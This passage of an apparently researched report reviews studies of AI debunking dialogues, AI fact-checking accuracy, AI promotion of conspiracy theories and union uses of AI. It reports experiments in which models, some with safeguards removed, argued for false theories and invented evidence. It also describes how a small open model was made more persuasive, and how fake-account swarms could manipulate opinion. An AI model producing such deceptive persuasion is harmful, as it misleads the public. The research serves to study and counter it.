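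More facts did not make the AI more persuasive. In the version with short replies, it wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, yet belief fell by at least as much. This suggests that whether the evidence answers the person's reasons matters more than how much evidence there is. But the GPT-4 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points between versions, so friendliness or apparent neutrality could still add a few points. It also removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

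The effect does not depend on people deferring to a machine. Belief fell by about 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI, though it fell more among those with higher trust. *Just the Facts* also cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the dialogues worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A well-prepared friend might therefore do as well as the AI.

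These results support supplying better counter-evidence, but most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23.1% of those who started above 50 ended below it after a full dialogue, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The average rating after the dialogue was 65.9.

After subtracting the control group's fall, the single message lowered belief by 10.4 points and the full dialogue by 13.2, so the message kept about 79% of the effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 100%. This matters for using the method outside a laboratory, because a search engine or social media account could deliver one message far more easily than a conversation. But the AI wrote each message for a person who had just explained their theory and their reasons. A public reply to a post can answer the person who wrote it, while other readers may believe the claim for different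 reasons.

It is harder to say how much better these dialogues are than ordinary corrections. Researchers often compare interventions using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) gives a d of 0.39 for ordinary corrections of false claims about science, while an earlier analysis by Chan and colleagues found 1.14 to 1.33. The full dialogue with GPT-5.2 had a d of 0.88. This is large partly because everyone in the analysis started in the top half of the scale, so the standard deviation was only about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the same 13-point fall would have a d of about 0.44. But conspiracy beliefs may be harder to change than beliefs about science, so a similar d could still be more impressive.

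### Theories about events that have just happened

An AI can draw on decades of research to answer someone who thinks the moon landings were fake, but it has much less information about a shooting that happened a week ago. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Their analysis included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt on Trump and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's death.

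Compared with an unrelated conversation, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts about the event did, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point. Facts seem to help far more when someone connects them to a person's particular suspicions.

The dialogues about Trump also make it less certain that facts account for most of the persuasion. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older theories. It more often urged people to wait for reliable information, asked what would change their minds and pointed out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot. The researchers did not test these tactics separately, so any of them might have produced the fall in belief. People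 may also be easier to persuade while a theory is new and they have little evidence for it.

The AI can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. The main analysis includes these conversations, but leaving them out made little difference to the immediate effects. On a real platform, though, people could share a screenshot of such a mistake as evidence of a cover-up.

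The two experiments had different results on whether the effect carries over to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Participants who had received the debunking dialogue had about half the odds, compared with other participants, of thinking that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, there was no significant difference between the groups' responses about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. The debunking group's belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after adjusting for which participants had returned to answer.

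Beliefs about elections seem to respond similarly. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI dialogue reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claims were wrong did, and the strongest believers' confidence fell most. Whether the AI tailored its arguments to their information or to their values made no significant difference. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to theories linked to prejudice against a group.

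### When AI fact-checks do not help

People also need to keep believing true news. Researchers therefore measure discernment, which is how much more people believe or share true content than false content. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 35% of false ones has a discernment of 25 points. If a fact-checker persuaded that person to disbelieve every headline, their discernment would fall to zero.

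The experiment in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, led by Matthew DeVerna, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw human fact-checks or answers from ChatGPT 3.5, or could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers. Separate groups said whether they believed each headline or would share it.

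Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing. ChatGPT's answers improved neither. Among people who had to see them, discernment fell by 4.5 points for belief and 0.4 points for sharing, though both changes could have been due to chance.

ChatGPT failed mainly because it was bad at confirming true news. It correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but of the 20 true ones it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Human fact-checks made people 15.6 points more likely to believe true headlines but barely changed belief in false ones, perhaps because many participants already doubted them. A checker that only spots falsehoods may therefore do little to help people tell true news from false.

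ChatGPT's fact-checks also did direct harm when they were wrong or uncertain. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it expressed uncertainty about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it by 9.8. Some people may have taken the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. A fact-checker should usually admit uncertainty, so developers need to find wording that does this without making a false story seem more likely.

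He, Horne and Nevo tested a much better checker in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, published in July 2026. They gave 705 Americans chatbots based on GPT-5.1, with live web search and instructions to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. One chatbot leaned left and drew on outlets such as The Guardian, while the other leaned right and drew on outlets such as Fox News. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after questioning a chatbot about it. In one experiment they used both chatbots, and in the other they chose one.

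| Headline and verdict | Change in trust when people used both chatbots | Change in trust when people chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, but the chatbot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, and the chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
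| False, but the chatbot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots reached the correct verdict on 80–91% of headlines, so they usually moved trust in the right direction. But a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by about as much as a correct one raised it, and people could not reliably tell which answers to ignore. The experiments also lacked a group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of each change may have come from rating them again.

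These figures help to explain why ChatGPT 3.5 did so badly. If a chatbot confirmed 90% of true headlines and called the other 10% false, the changes from the experiment in which people used both chatbots imply that average trust in true headlines would rise by about 0.74 points (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96). With ChatGPT's record of 15% confirmed, 20% called false and 65% left unsure, trust would fall by about 0.46 points. For the same record, the figures from the other experiment, in which an "unverifiable" verdict slightly raised trust in true headlines, imply a rise of 0.08 points. Either way, people would gain almost nothing from a checker that rejects nearly all false headlines but can rarely confirm true ones.

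The survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity also found that fact-checks from newer AI models make beliefs more accurate. The failure of ChatGPT 3.5 is therefore weak evidence that current models would fail on ordinary news. It is stronger evidence about breaking news and new pictures, where current models still make many mistakes or find too little evidence to reach a verdict.

### From belief to conduct

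Most debunking experiments measure people's beliefs a few minutes after the conversation, and some also ask what they intend to do. In one of the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their conspiracy theory and to ignore or argue against people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but it was already low and had little room to fall.

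After the Kirk experiment, support for political violence averaged 12.1 out of 100 in the debunking group and 12.0 among people who had discussed something unrelated. There is no sign here that weakening a conspiracy belief makes people less violent. But this is little evidence about the few people who might act on such a belief, because a survey of about a thousand people will include hardly any of them.

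Sharing is easier to study. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to write mock social media posts after talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory. Conversations that debunked the theory greatly improved the posts, but participants didn't have to publish them under their own names or face friends who disagreed. The best evidence on real behaviour still comes from Community Notes, which roughly halve later reposts. Some users may hold back to avoid embarrassment while still believing the claim, but that may be enough to limit the spread of propaganda.

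Evidence on voting is much weaker. *Dialogues on Democracy* was conducted before the 2024 election but measured confidence in claims of fraud, not turnout or votes. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found that giving Republicans many accurate, balanced facts about elections lastingly increased their confidence in American elections and their belief that those of 2020 and 2024 were free of widespread fraud. Earlier attempts to change these beliefs with facts had failed, so the result is important even if it changed no votes.

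A voter who stops believing that the 2020 election was stolen may still prefer the same party on taxes, immigration or abortion. The change in belief might affect turnout more than vote choice, since people who think officials ignore their ballots have less reason to cast them. It might also make the voter more willing to accept a defeat. Researchers could test the effect on turnout by matching participants to American voter files, which record whether someone voted but not for whom.

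Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose 60% of a control group votes, and a correction raises turnout to 61%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 38,000 people in each group. *Just the Facts* had 2,193 people in total, and an experiment of that size would probably miss the effect.

Vaccination offers a better test, because clinics record it and the decision often depends directly on beliefs about safety. But years of research without AI suggest that better information only sometimes increases vaccination. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination* reviewed 34 studies of programmes for parents about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Most of the programmes tried to change parents' knowledge and attitudes. Sixteen studies found that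 more children started, received or completed the vaccination, six had mixed results and twelve found no improvement.

Not all of these programmes corrected false beliefs, so their record is only a rough guide to debunking. But it shows that many things other than belief can prevent vaccination. A parent who no longer thinks the vaccine is dangerous may still put off the appointment, lack the money or have a partner who objects.

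Suppose 1,000 parents believe a false claim about the vaccine, and a dialogue changes their beliefs as much as the one with GPT-5.2 changed those of conspiracy believers. About 216 more parents would doubt the claim than without the dialogue. If the claim was the main obstacle to vaccination for half of those 216, and half of that group then made and kept an appointment, the dialogue would lead to 54 more vaccinations. That would be a worthwhile gain from a cheap tool, but it is a quarter of the number of parents whose beliefs changed.

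A direct test of whether a debunking dialogue changes behaviour would use vaccination as the main outcome and measure beliefs as a possible explanation for any change. It could use the same design as *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a cluster randomised trial of a chatbot for parents of girls in middle school. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups instead of individuals. This suits a chatbot because parents who know each other may share what they learned from it, which would blur the comparison if only some of them had access.

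### Who would choose a correction

Paid participants have a reason to finish a conversation that they might otherwise never start. Those in *Just the Facts* did not know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, so they were not seeking a correction. But they were more educated and less religious than Americans overall, and may not include the most committed believers. The 2024 study also found an 11-point fall among less attentive people recruited through another survey company, which suggests that the effect does not depend on participants being unusually attentive.

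Some participants left even though they were being paid. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the full dialogue dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those assigned to the single message. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking dialogue, three left the unrelated conversation and nobody left the fact list. The debunking group was about twice as large as each of the others. The researchers counted people who left as unchanged, so dropout does not explain the results. But it suggests that long arguments would lose many more people outside a study.

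The number of people a correction reaches could matter more than how much it changes each person's belief. Suppose 2% of believers would talk to a debunking chatbot that lowers their belief by 13.2 points, while 30% would read a single tailored message in their search results that lowers it by 10.4 points. The chatbot would lower average belief among all believers by about 0.3 points (0.02 × 13.2), and the message by about 3.1 points (0.30 × 10.4). The 2% and 30% are invented, but the message would have the larger effect as long as it reached about 1.3 times as many people as the chatbot.

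Even people who are offered a fact-check often ignore it. When DeVerna's participants could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened very few. When ChatGPT had correctly rejected a false headline, those who opened its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. This may be because people check headlines they already find plausible, so it does not show that the answers misled them. Those who opened answers were also more willing to share headlines of every kind. People who use a fact-checker may therefore be the most active sharers, which would increase both the benefit of accurate checks and the harm of inaccurate ones.

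People also judge an answer partly by what they already believe. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. People who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change or were used to ChatGPT found the claims and answers more credible, and these differences mattered more than how ChatGPT wrote. A correction may therefore seem more convincing to people who already agree with it than to people who are misinformed.

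When He, Horne and Nevo let people choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The chatbot's politics had little effect on how much people's trust in headlines changed. The main exception was true headlines that went against a participant's politics, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be on the other side. A like-minded chatbot could therefore help people accept unwelcome news if the chatbot is accurate. The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate, confirming 80–86% of true headlines compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one, and its users had no easy way to notice the difference.

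## Does AI help the liar as much as the corrector?

An AI arguing for a conspiracy theory can raise people's belief in it about as much as an AI arguing against it can lower that belief. Debunking has a clearer advantage over promotion in its effect on what people say they would post, and at least one leading model has mostly refused to promote false theories. But outside experiments, a propagandist can choose a model that doesn't refuse, hide who is speaking, and approach people who never asked for a conversation.

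### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In their 2026 study of 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues compared LLM dialogues meant to debunk conspiracy theories with ones meant to promote them. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The LLM was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant then rated it again. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

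| Model | Rise in belief when it promoted the theory | Fall in belief when it debunked the theory | Share of its claims that were false when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
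| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. The standard version promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against it in 62.5%, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people the model was supposed to mislead.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds without significantly weakening its debunking. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued the other side once it began to present accurate facts. This shows that a model can distinguish true claims from false ones well enough to follow such a rule. But the rule would not stop a propagandist, who writes the instructions and would leave it out. It can offer protection only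 if it is built into the model, as something like it seems to be in GPT-5.2.

True statements can also mislead. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by about 11 points. A chatbot could say that aircraft leave white trails, that governments have seeded clouds to make rain and that some military research is secret, and let the listener conclude that the trails come from a secret programme. Each of those statements is true, so a fact-checker who examined them one by one would find nothing to correct.

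Participants in the first two experiments also thought the promoting AI made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, including only those where the model had followed its instructions, they reported higher ratings for the debunking AI. It is therefore unclear which kind of conversation people prefer.

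### Taking the lie back

After the conversations in which the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied to them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending slightly lower than before the study began. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation with standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction.

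The second AI had advantages that real correctors would rarely have. It had a transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions, it reached people within minutes, and the researchers required everyone to talk to it. Outside a study, a fact-checker is unlikely to know who has been talking to a propagandist's chatbot or what it told them.

In the results from standard GPT-4o, a lie raised belief by 11.9 points and a correction lowered it by 15.4. With effects of that size, a correction would have to reach about 77% of the people who heard the lie to bring average belief back to where it started. If it reached only 10%, average belief would stay 10.4 points higher than before the lie. A correction that came a week later might work less well, but the study did not test this.

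### Does debunking keep the upper hand?

Costello and colleagues still see reasons for optimism. Debunking was more likely than promoting to cause large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of the promoting group. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage in these large shifts.

The rating scale may explain part of the difference. Participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but could not rise by more than 35. Propagandists may not need large changes anyway. Those who want people to distrust an election result may only need to make many voters a little less sure of it.

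The results on posting are stronger. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, the share who would publicly support it rose by less than 9 points, and neither model's increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no clear change. People may be more cautious about posting a doubtful claim than about believing it, because posting it could damage their reputation.

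Costello and colleagues conclude that debunking might win even if chatbots on both sides compete for the same audience. By their figures, a propagandist's chatbot that talked to 10,000 people would persuade at most about 880 more of them to support the theory publicly. A debunking chatbot could offset this effect by talking to about 3,700 people.

But a propagandist with a swarm can spread the message through a thousand fake accounts, which have no reputations to protect, without relying on people who have been persuaded. The accounts could also silence sceptics by making belief in the theory seem more common than it is. The experiment did not test this, because each participant talked to one AI and saw no other people's opinions. And because people vote in private, a change in belief can matter even if they never post about it.

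### Facts persuade, whether or not they are true

Studies of ordinary political persuasion help explain why lies and corrections work about equally well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Of the eight strategies they tried, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, giving facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

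Giving the model information about a person's existing views or background added only 0.4 points on average. This somewhat eases the fear of propaganda tailored from personal data, although any chatbot can still respond to what someone tells it during the conversation.

About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% for other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

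The inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since they did not make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A corrector who tells the truth therefore seems to lose no persuasiveness on each claim. But the liar can make more claims, because there may be only two or three solid facts about a new rumour, while a model that is free to invent evidence can always produce more.

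In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), brief conversations with chatbots moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Scientific American reports that the study included about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and that the largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The chatbots were less persuasive when they offered no evidence.

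The models were also less accurate when arguing for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". An honest campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to people who think they are chatting with another person.

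### People against machines

AI's speed helps both sides if both use it, but a corrector without AI is at a serious disadvantage against a propagandist who uses it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours each preparing, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

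The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A journalist or volunteer who answers a chatbot by hand would face the same disadvantage in speed and length, without the debaters' training.

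Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Propaganda may therefore have to be repeated to have a lasting effect, but a false story released in the last week of a campaign could influence votes before its effect fades.

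AI can also prompt people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and child poverty. In their second experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Facts raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could combine all the strategies.

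Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. A propagandist could therefore mobilise sympathisers without making a false claim. A union or charity could use the same method honestly.

### How the two sides compare outside experiments

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one American voter costs $48–$74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. These figures include the cost of getting voters' attention. Chen and colleagues also found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand. The estimate does not distinguish honest campaigns from dishonest ones.

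A corrector probably pays more per message than a liar, because someone has to check the facts. Checking the 37 claims in one of the AI's conversations would have cost about $3.30 at the late-2024 price of the reasoning model o1-preview. A liar could skip that expense and also doesn't have to wait for evidence, which is scarcest just after an event.

It is harder to say who has the advantage in reach. The researchers paid participants to talk, and in the study with the debaters the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people will give a stranger online that much time, whether the stranger is honest or not. Most propaganda on social media consists of posts, and in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a single written message. These studies therefore probably overstate the effect of most fake accounts. OpenAI found that covert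 operations typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, so they still have to attract an audience.

The propagandist has more freedom to choose that audience, though. A debunking chatbot usually waits for someone to start a conversation, while an account posing as a neighbour can join an existing one and focus on members who seem undecided. The participants Costello and colleagues recruited were also undecided, so their results may be a better guide to what such an account could do than to how well a debunking chatbot would work on committed believers.

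Politicians can also damage a corrector's credibility. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying the model was biased against the participant's party made the correction 28% less effective. Most of the effect survived, but the attack took much less effort than the correction, which required a conversation. An AI posing as a neighbour with no known politics would be harder to discredit this way.

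Safeguards on leading models limit the propagandist only if other models are much worse. Hackenburg and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They did this by having another model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9.

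Copying the method would take some work, because the model that chose the replies had learned from 56,283 conversations in which researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, and few propagandists have such data. Partly because such data could help propagandists, the researchers who tested AI against debaters have kept most of their transcripts private. But a propagandist may not need the extra persuasiveness. Three of the four leading models that Costello and colleagues tested in 2026 promoted conspiracy theories when asked, with their normal safeguards in place.

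### Why honest swarms may not cancel dishonest ones

If AI helps both sides, defenders could in theory answer a malicious swarm with a well-meaning one. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two would cancel out. Platforms often reward posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty, so a propagandist's messages may travel further than a careful reply. Honest groups also won't impersonate people, deceive them or exploit their emotional biases, which are the methods that make malicious swarms effective. Nobody has yet tested this argument by running opposing swarms on a real platform.

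Experiments suggest that a chatbot loses little persuasiveness by saying it is an AI. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It was equally persuasive whether it said it was a human or an AI, and there was still no significant difference five weeks later.

Honesty is a much greater disadvantage when the aim is to show how many people hold a view. A thousand AI agents posing as a tenant's neighbours can make a rent increase seem popular among them, but a thousand agents that oppose it and are labelled as AI give her no evidence of what her neighbours think.

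Defenders would not repair the damage from fake commenters by adding their own. Suppose 30 workers comment on a union petition and 21 of them, or 70%, support it. The employer adds 200 invented opponents, and the union's friends add 200 invented supporters. Now 51% of the comments support the petition, and a worker reading them cannot tell that most of her real colleagues are in favour. If she learned that both sides had cheated, she would also have reason to distrust the next honest count.

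### Defensive agents in a government's hands

Besides independent oversight, Schroeder and colleagues set other conditions for openly labelled defensive agents. The public could inspect the criteria for calling something a manipulative campaign. The agents would act only where defenders had verified manipulation, and would post sparingly to avoid crowding out human voices.

The group also suggests using these agents to warn communities before a campaign takes hold. This is hard to reconcile with the rule about verified manipulation, because there is nothing to verify before a campaign starts. A government could use such an exception to send agents into almost any discussion by predicting that someone was about to manipulate it.

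Even an honest government would make mistakes. If officials sent agents to answer every channel flagged in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's hardest Telegram test, about four-fifths of the targets would be genuine channels flagged by mistake. A label would tell the people running them that the message came from the state, but it might also frighten them by revealing that the state had marked them as suspicious.

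A less honest government could classify a tenants' movement or an opposition party as a manipulative campaign and bury its posts under official replies. Some states already use AI for similar purposes. Anthropic reports that it has disrupted operations by state propaganda institutions, and describes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

Labelling the agents as the government's could also make them less convincing. If telling people that a chatbot is biased against their party weakens its corrections, opposition voters may be especially hard for a government's agents to persuade. An independent fact-checking group might persuade more of those voters and have less power to silence anyone, but it would need money and platforms' data, which governments can obtain more easily.

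## Have AI tools strengthened unions and other organisers?

Unions use AI mainly to search their contracts and old grievances, which probably saves their staff time. There is much less evidence that using AI has led to union recognition, higher pay or better contracts. The best-documented results come from gig workers who pooled their pay records, and those projects relied more on ordinary statistics than on AI. Employers have similar software for bargaining and can also monitor workers in ways no union can match.

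### Contract chatbots and grievance files

Local 1-2, the largest branch of the Utility Workers Union of America, has nearly 8,000 members and decades of grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken the union contract. In *AI on the Union Side*, Dillon, the union's executive vice president, describes how the branch used AI to turn years of grievance files into searchable records of dates, contract clauses, supervisors and settlement terms. The branch's secretary-treasurer, who was once a steward (an employee who represents colleagues), had pushed for the system because representatives spent so much time looking for information.

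The national union has begun adding AI to its contract database so that negotiators can search for a topic such as severance pay, even when contracts word it differently. Another branch, Local 18007, is working on a chatbot that would answer members' routine questions and send harder ones to a steward. Dillon gives no figures for hours saved or grievances won, and writes about much of this in the future tense.

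UNITE HERE, which represents more than 300,000 hospitality and service workers, has a similar search tool for negotiators. According to Harvey Mudd College's *RAG-powered Union Contract Explorer* (2026), students there built the tool around a locally run LLM to protect privacy, and it cites the contract clauses it relies on.

The Workers Lab, an American organisation that develops technology for labour groups, built a contract chatbot for Local 503 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). The Workers Lab's *Technology for the Labor Movement* reports that the union introduced the chatbot to more than 400 worker leaders and that over 77% adopted it. The report does not define adoption, which could mean weekly use or a single question. Worker leaders also have more reason than most members to consult a contract, so adoption may be lower among other members.

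### A grievance from question to contract

Suppose a firefighter's captain refuses her leave request on a Monday, and she asks a union chatbot how long she has to complain. myUnionIQ's *Built by a Firefighter, for Every Union*, a seller's web page, shows a sample answer that gives a deadline of eight calendar days, cites the article of the contract and recommends calling the steward. She therefore has until Tuesday of the following week. If the chatbot had wrongly said eight working days, she might have waited until that Thursday, and the employer could have rejected a strong complaint for being late. She can avoid this by reading the deadline in the cited article herself.

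Her steward then wants to know how similar disputes ended. Suppose the branch has 1,200 old files and each takes ten minutes to read. Nobody has the 200 hours needed to read them all, but if AI picks out 40 about refused leave, the steward can read those in under seven hours. If the software includes a file about overtime by mistake, the steward will notice and it will do little harm. But if it misses the one settlement in which the employer conceded the same point, the steward will probably never find out. The branch could estimate how often the software misses relevant files by having someone read a random sample of those it left out.

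Dillon also hopes AI will reveal patterns, such as a supervisor whose decisions cause an unusual number of disputes. Suppose 24 of the 40 leave grievances involve the same captain. If he handles 60% of all leave requests, that is the number one would expect. To tell whether 24 is unusually high, the union would need to know how many requests each captain received, and the employer probably holds those figures.

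The union might deal with the problem in its next contract by proposing that leave counts as approved unless a captain refuses it in writing within five days. An AI search could quickly find other employers that have accepted such a clause. Negotiators would still have to read each clause themselves, because if an AI summary turned "may approve" into "must approve", the employer's lawyers could easily use the error to discredit the whole proposal.

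If the two sides agree, members need to know what they are voting on. *Copilot Is My Copilot* (Casillas, 2025), a presentation by an arbitrator and mediator, includes an AI-written summary of sick leave in a new contract. The summary gives a combined rate of 0.03654 hours of leave per paid hour, or 76 hours a year for someone paid for 2,080 hours. But it also lists two separate kinds of leave, at 0.025 and 0.01731 hours per paid hour, which add up to 88 hours a year. The mistake could be in the summary or in the contract, but either way, members could not tell from the summary whether they were voting for an extra day and a half of sick leave.

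In another example from the presentation, an AI compared 3,792 hours of sick leave in 2023 with 2,900 in 2024 and concluded that new rules had encouraged employees to take less. A milder flu season or a smaller workforce could also have caused the drop. If nobody challenged the conclusion, the employer might use it in the next round of bargaining to argue for even stricter rules.

### WorkIt at Walmart

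Labour organisers were experimenting with AI well before modern chatbots. In 2016 OUR Walmart, a group of activist employees that was not a union, released an app called WorkIt after testing it with 200 people, according to PYMNTS. IBM's Watson software answered common questions on topics such as leave, pay and legal rights, while staff and trained volunteers handled harder ones. Workers could also talk to each other in chat rooms. According to HuffPost's *Labor Organizers Look To Apps To Reach Wider Audiences*, by 2018 a union branch in Washington state was testing its own version, which it hoped to offer to all 46,000 members, and an Australian union also had one.

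Dan Schlademan, who helped to launch OUR Walmart, told HuffPost that the WorkIt app had helped the group to gather material for a report on family leave and to organise the delivery of a petition signed by 100,000 employees in 2017. The following January, Walmart raised its starting wage to $11 an hour and changed its leave policy. It is hard to know how much WorkIt contributed to these gains. OUR Walmart also had Facebook groups with more than 100,000 members and a partner that campaigned for paid leave, and Walmart may have needed to raise pay to attract staff.

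Carmen Rojas, who then ran The Workers Lab, told HuffPost that the organisation had yet to see an app that was a game-changer for workers. She said its most successful projects had used no technology at all, and that many people who click on something will not strike or take other direct action. The Workers Lab now builds chatbots, and today's models can answer far more questions than Watson could. But better answers about holiday pay may do little to persuade a frightened worker to strike. Teachers in West Virginia and Oklahoma went on strike in 2018 and won pay rises, coordinating largely through Facebook and Twitter.

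### Workers who audit their own pay

Most gig workers have no union contract to search, and an algorithm often sets their pay. Shipt, an American delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it replaced this formula with one it did not publish. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022), Calacci and Pentland describe the Shipt Calculator, a chatbot they developed with workers to find out what had changed.

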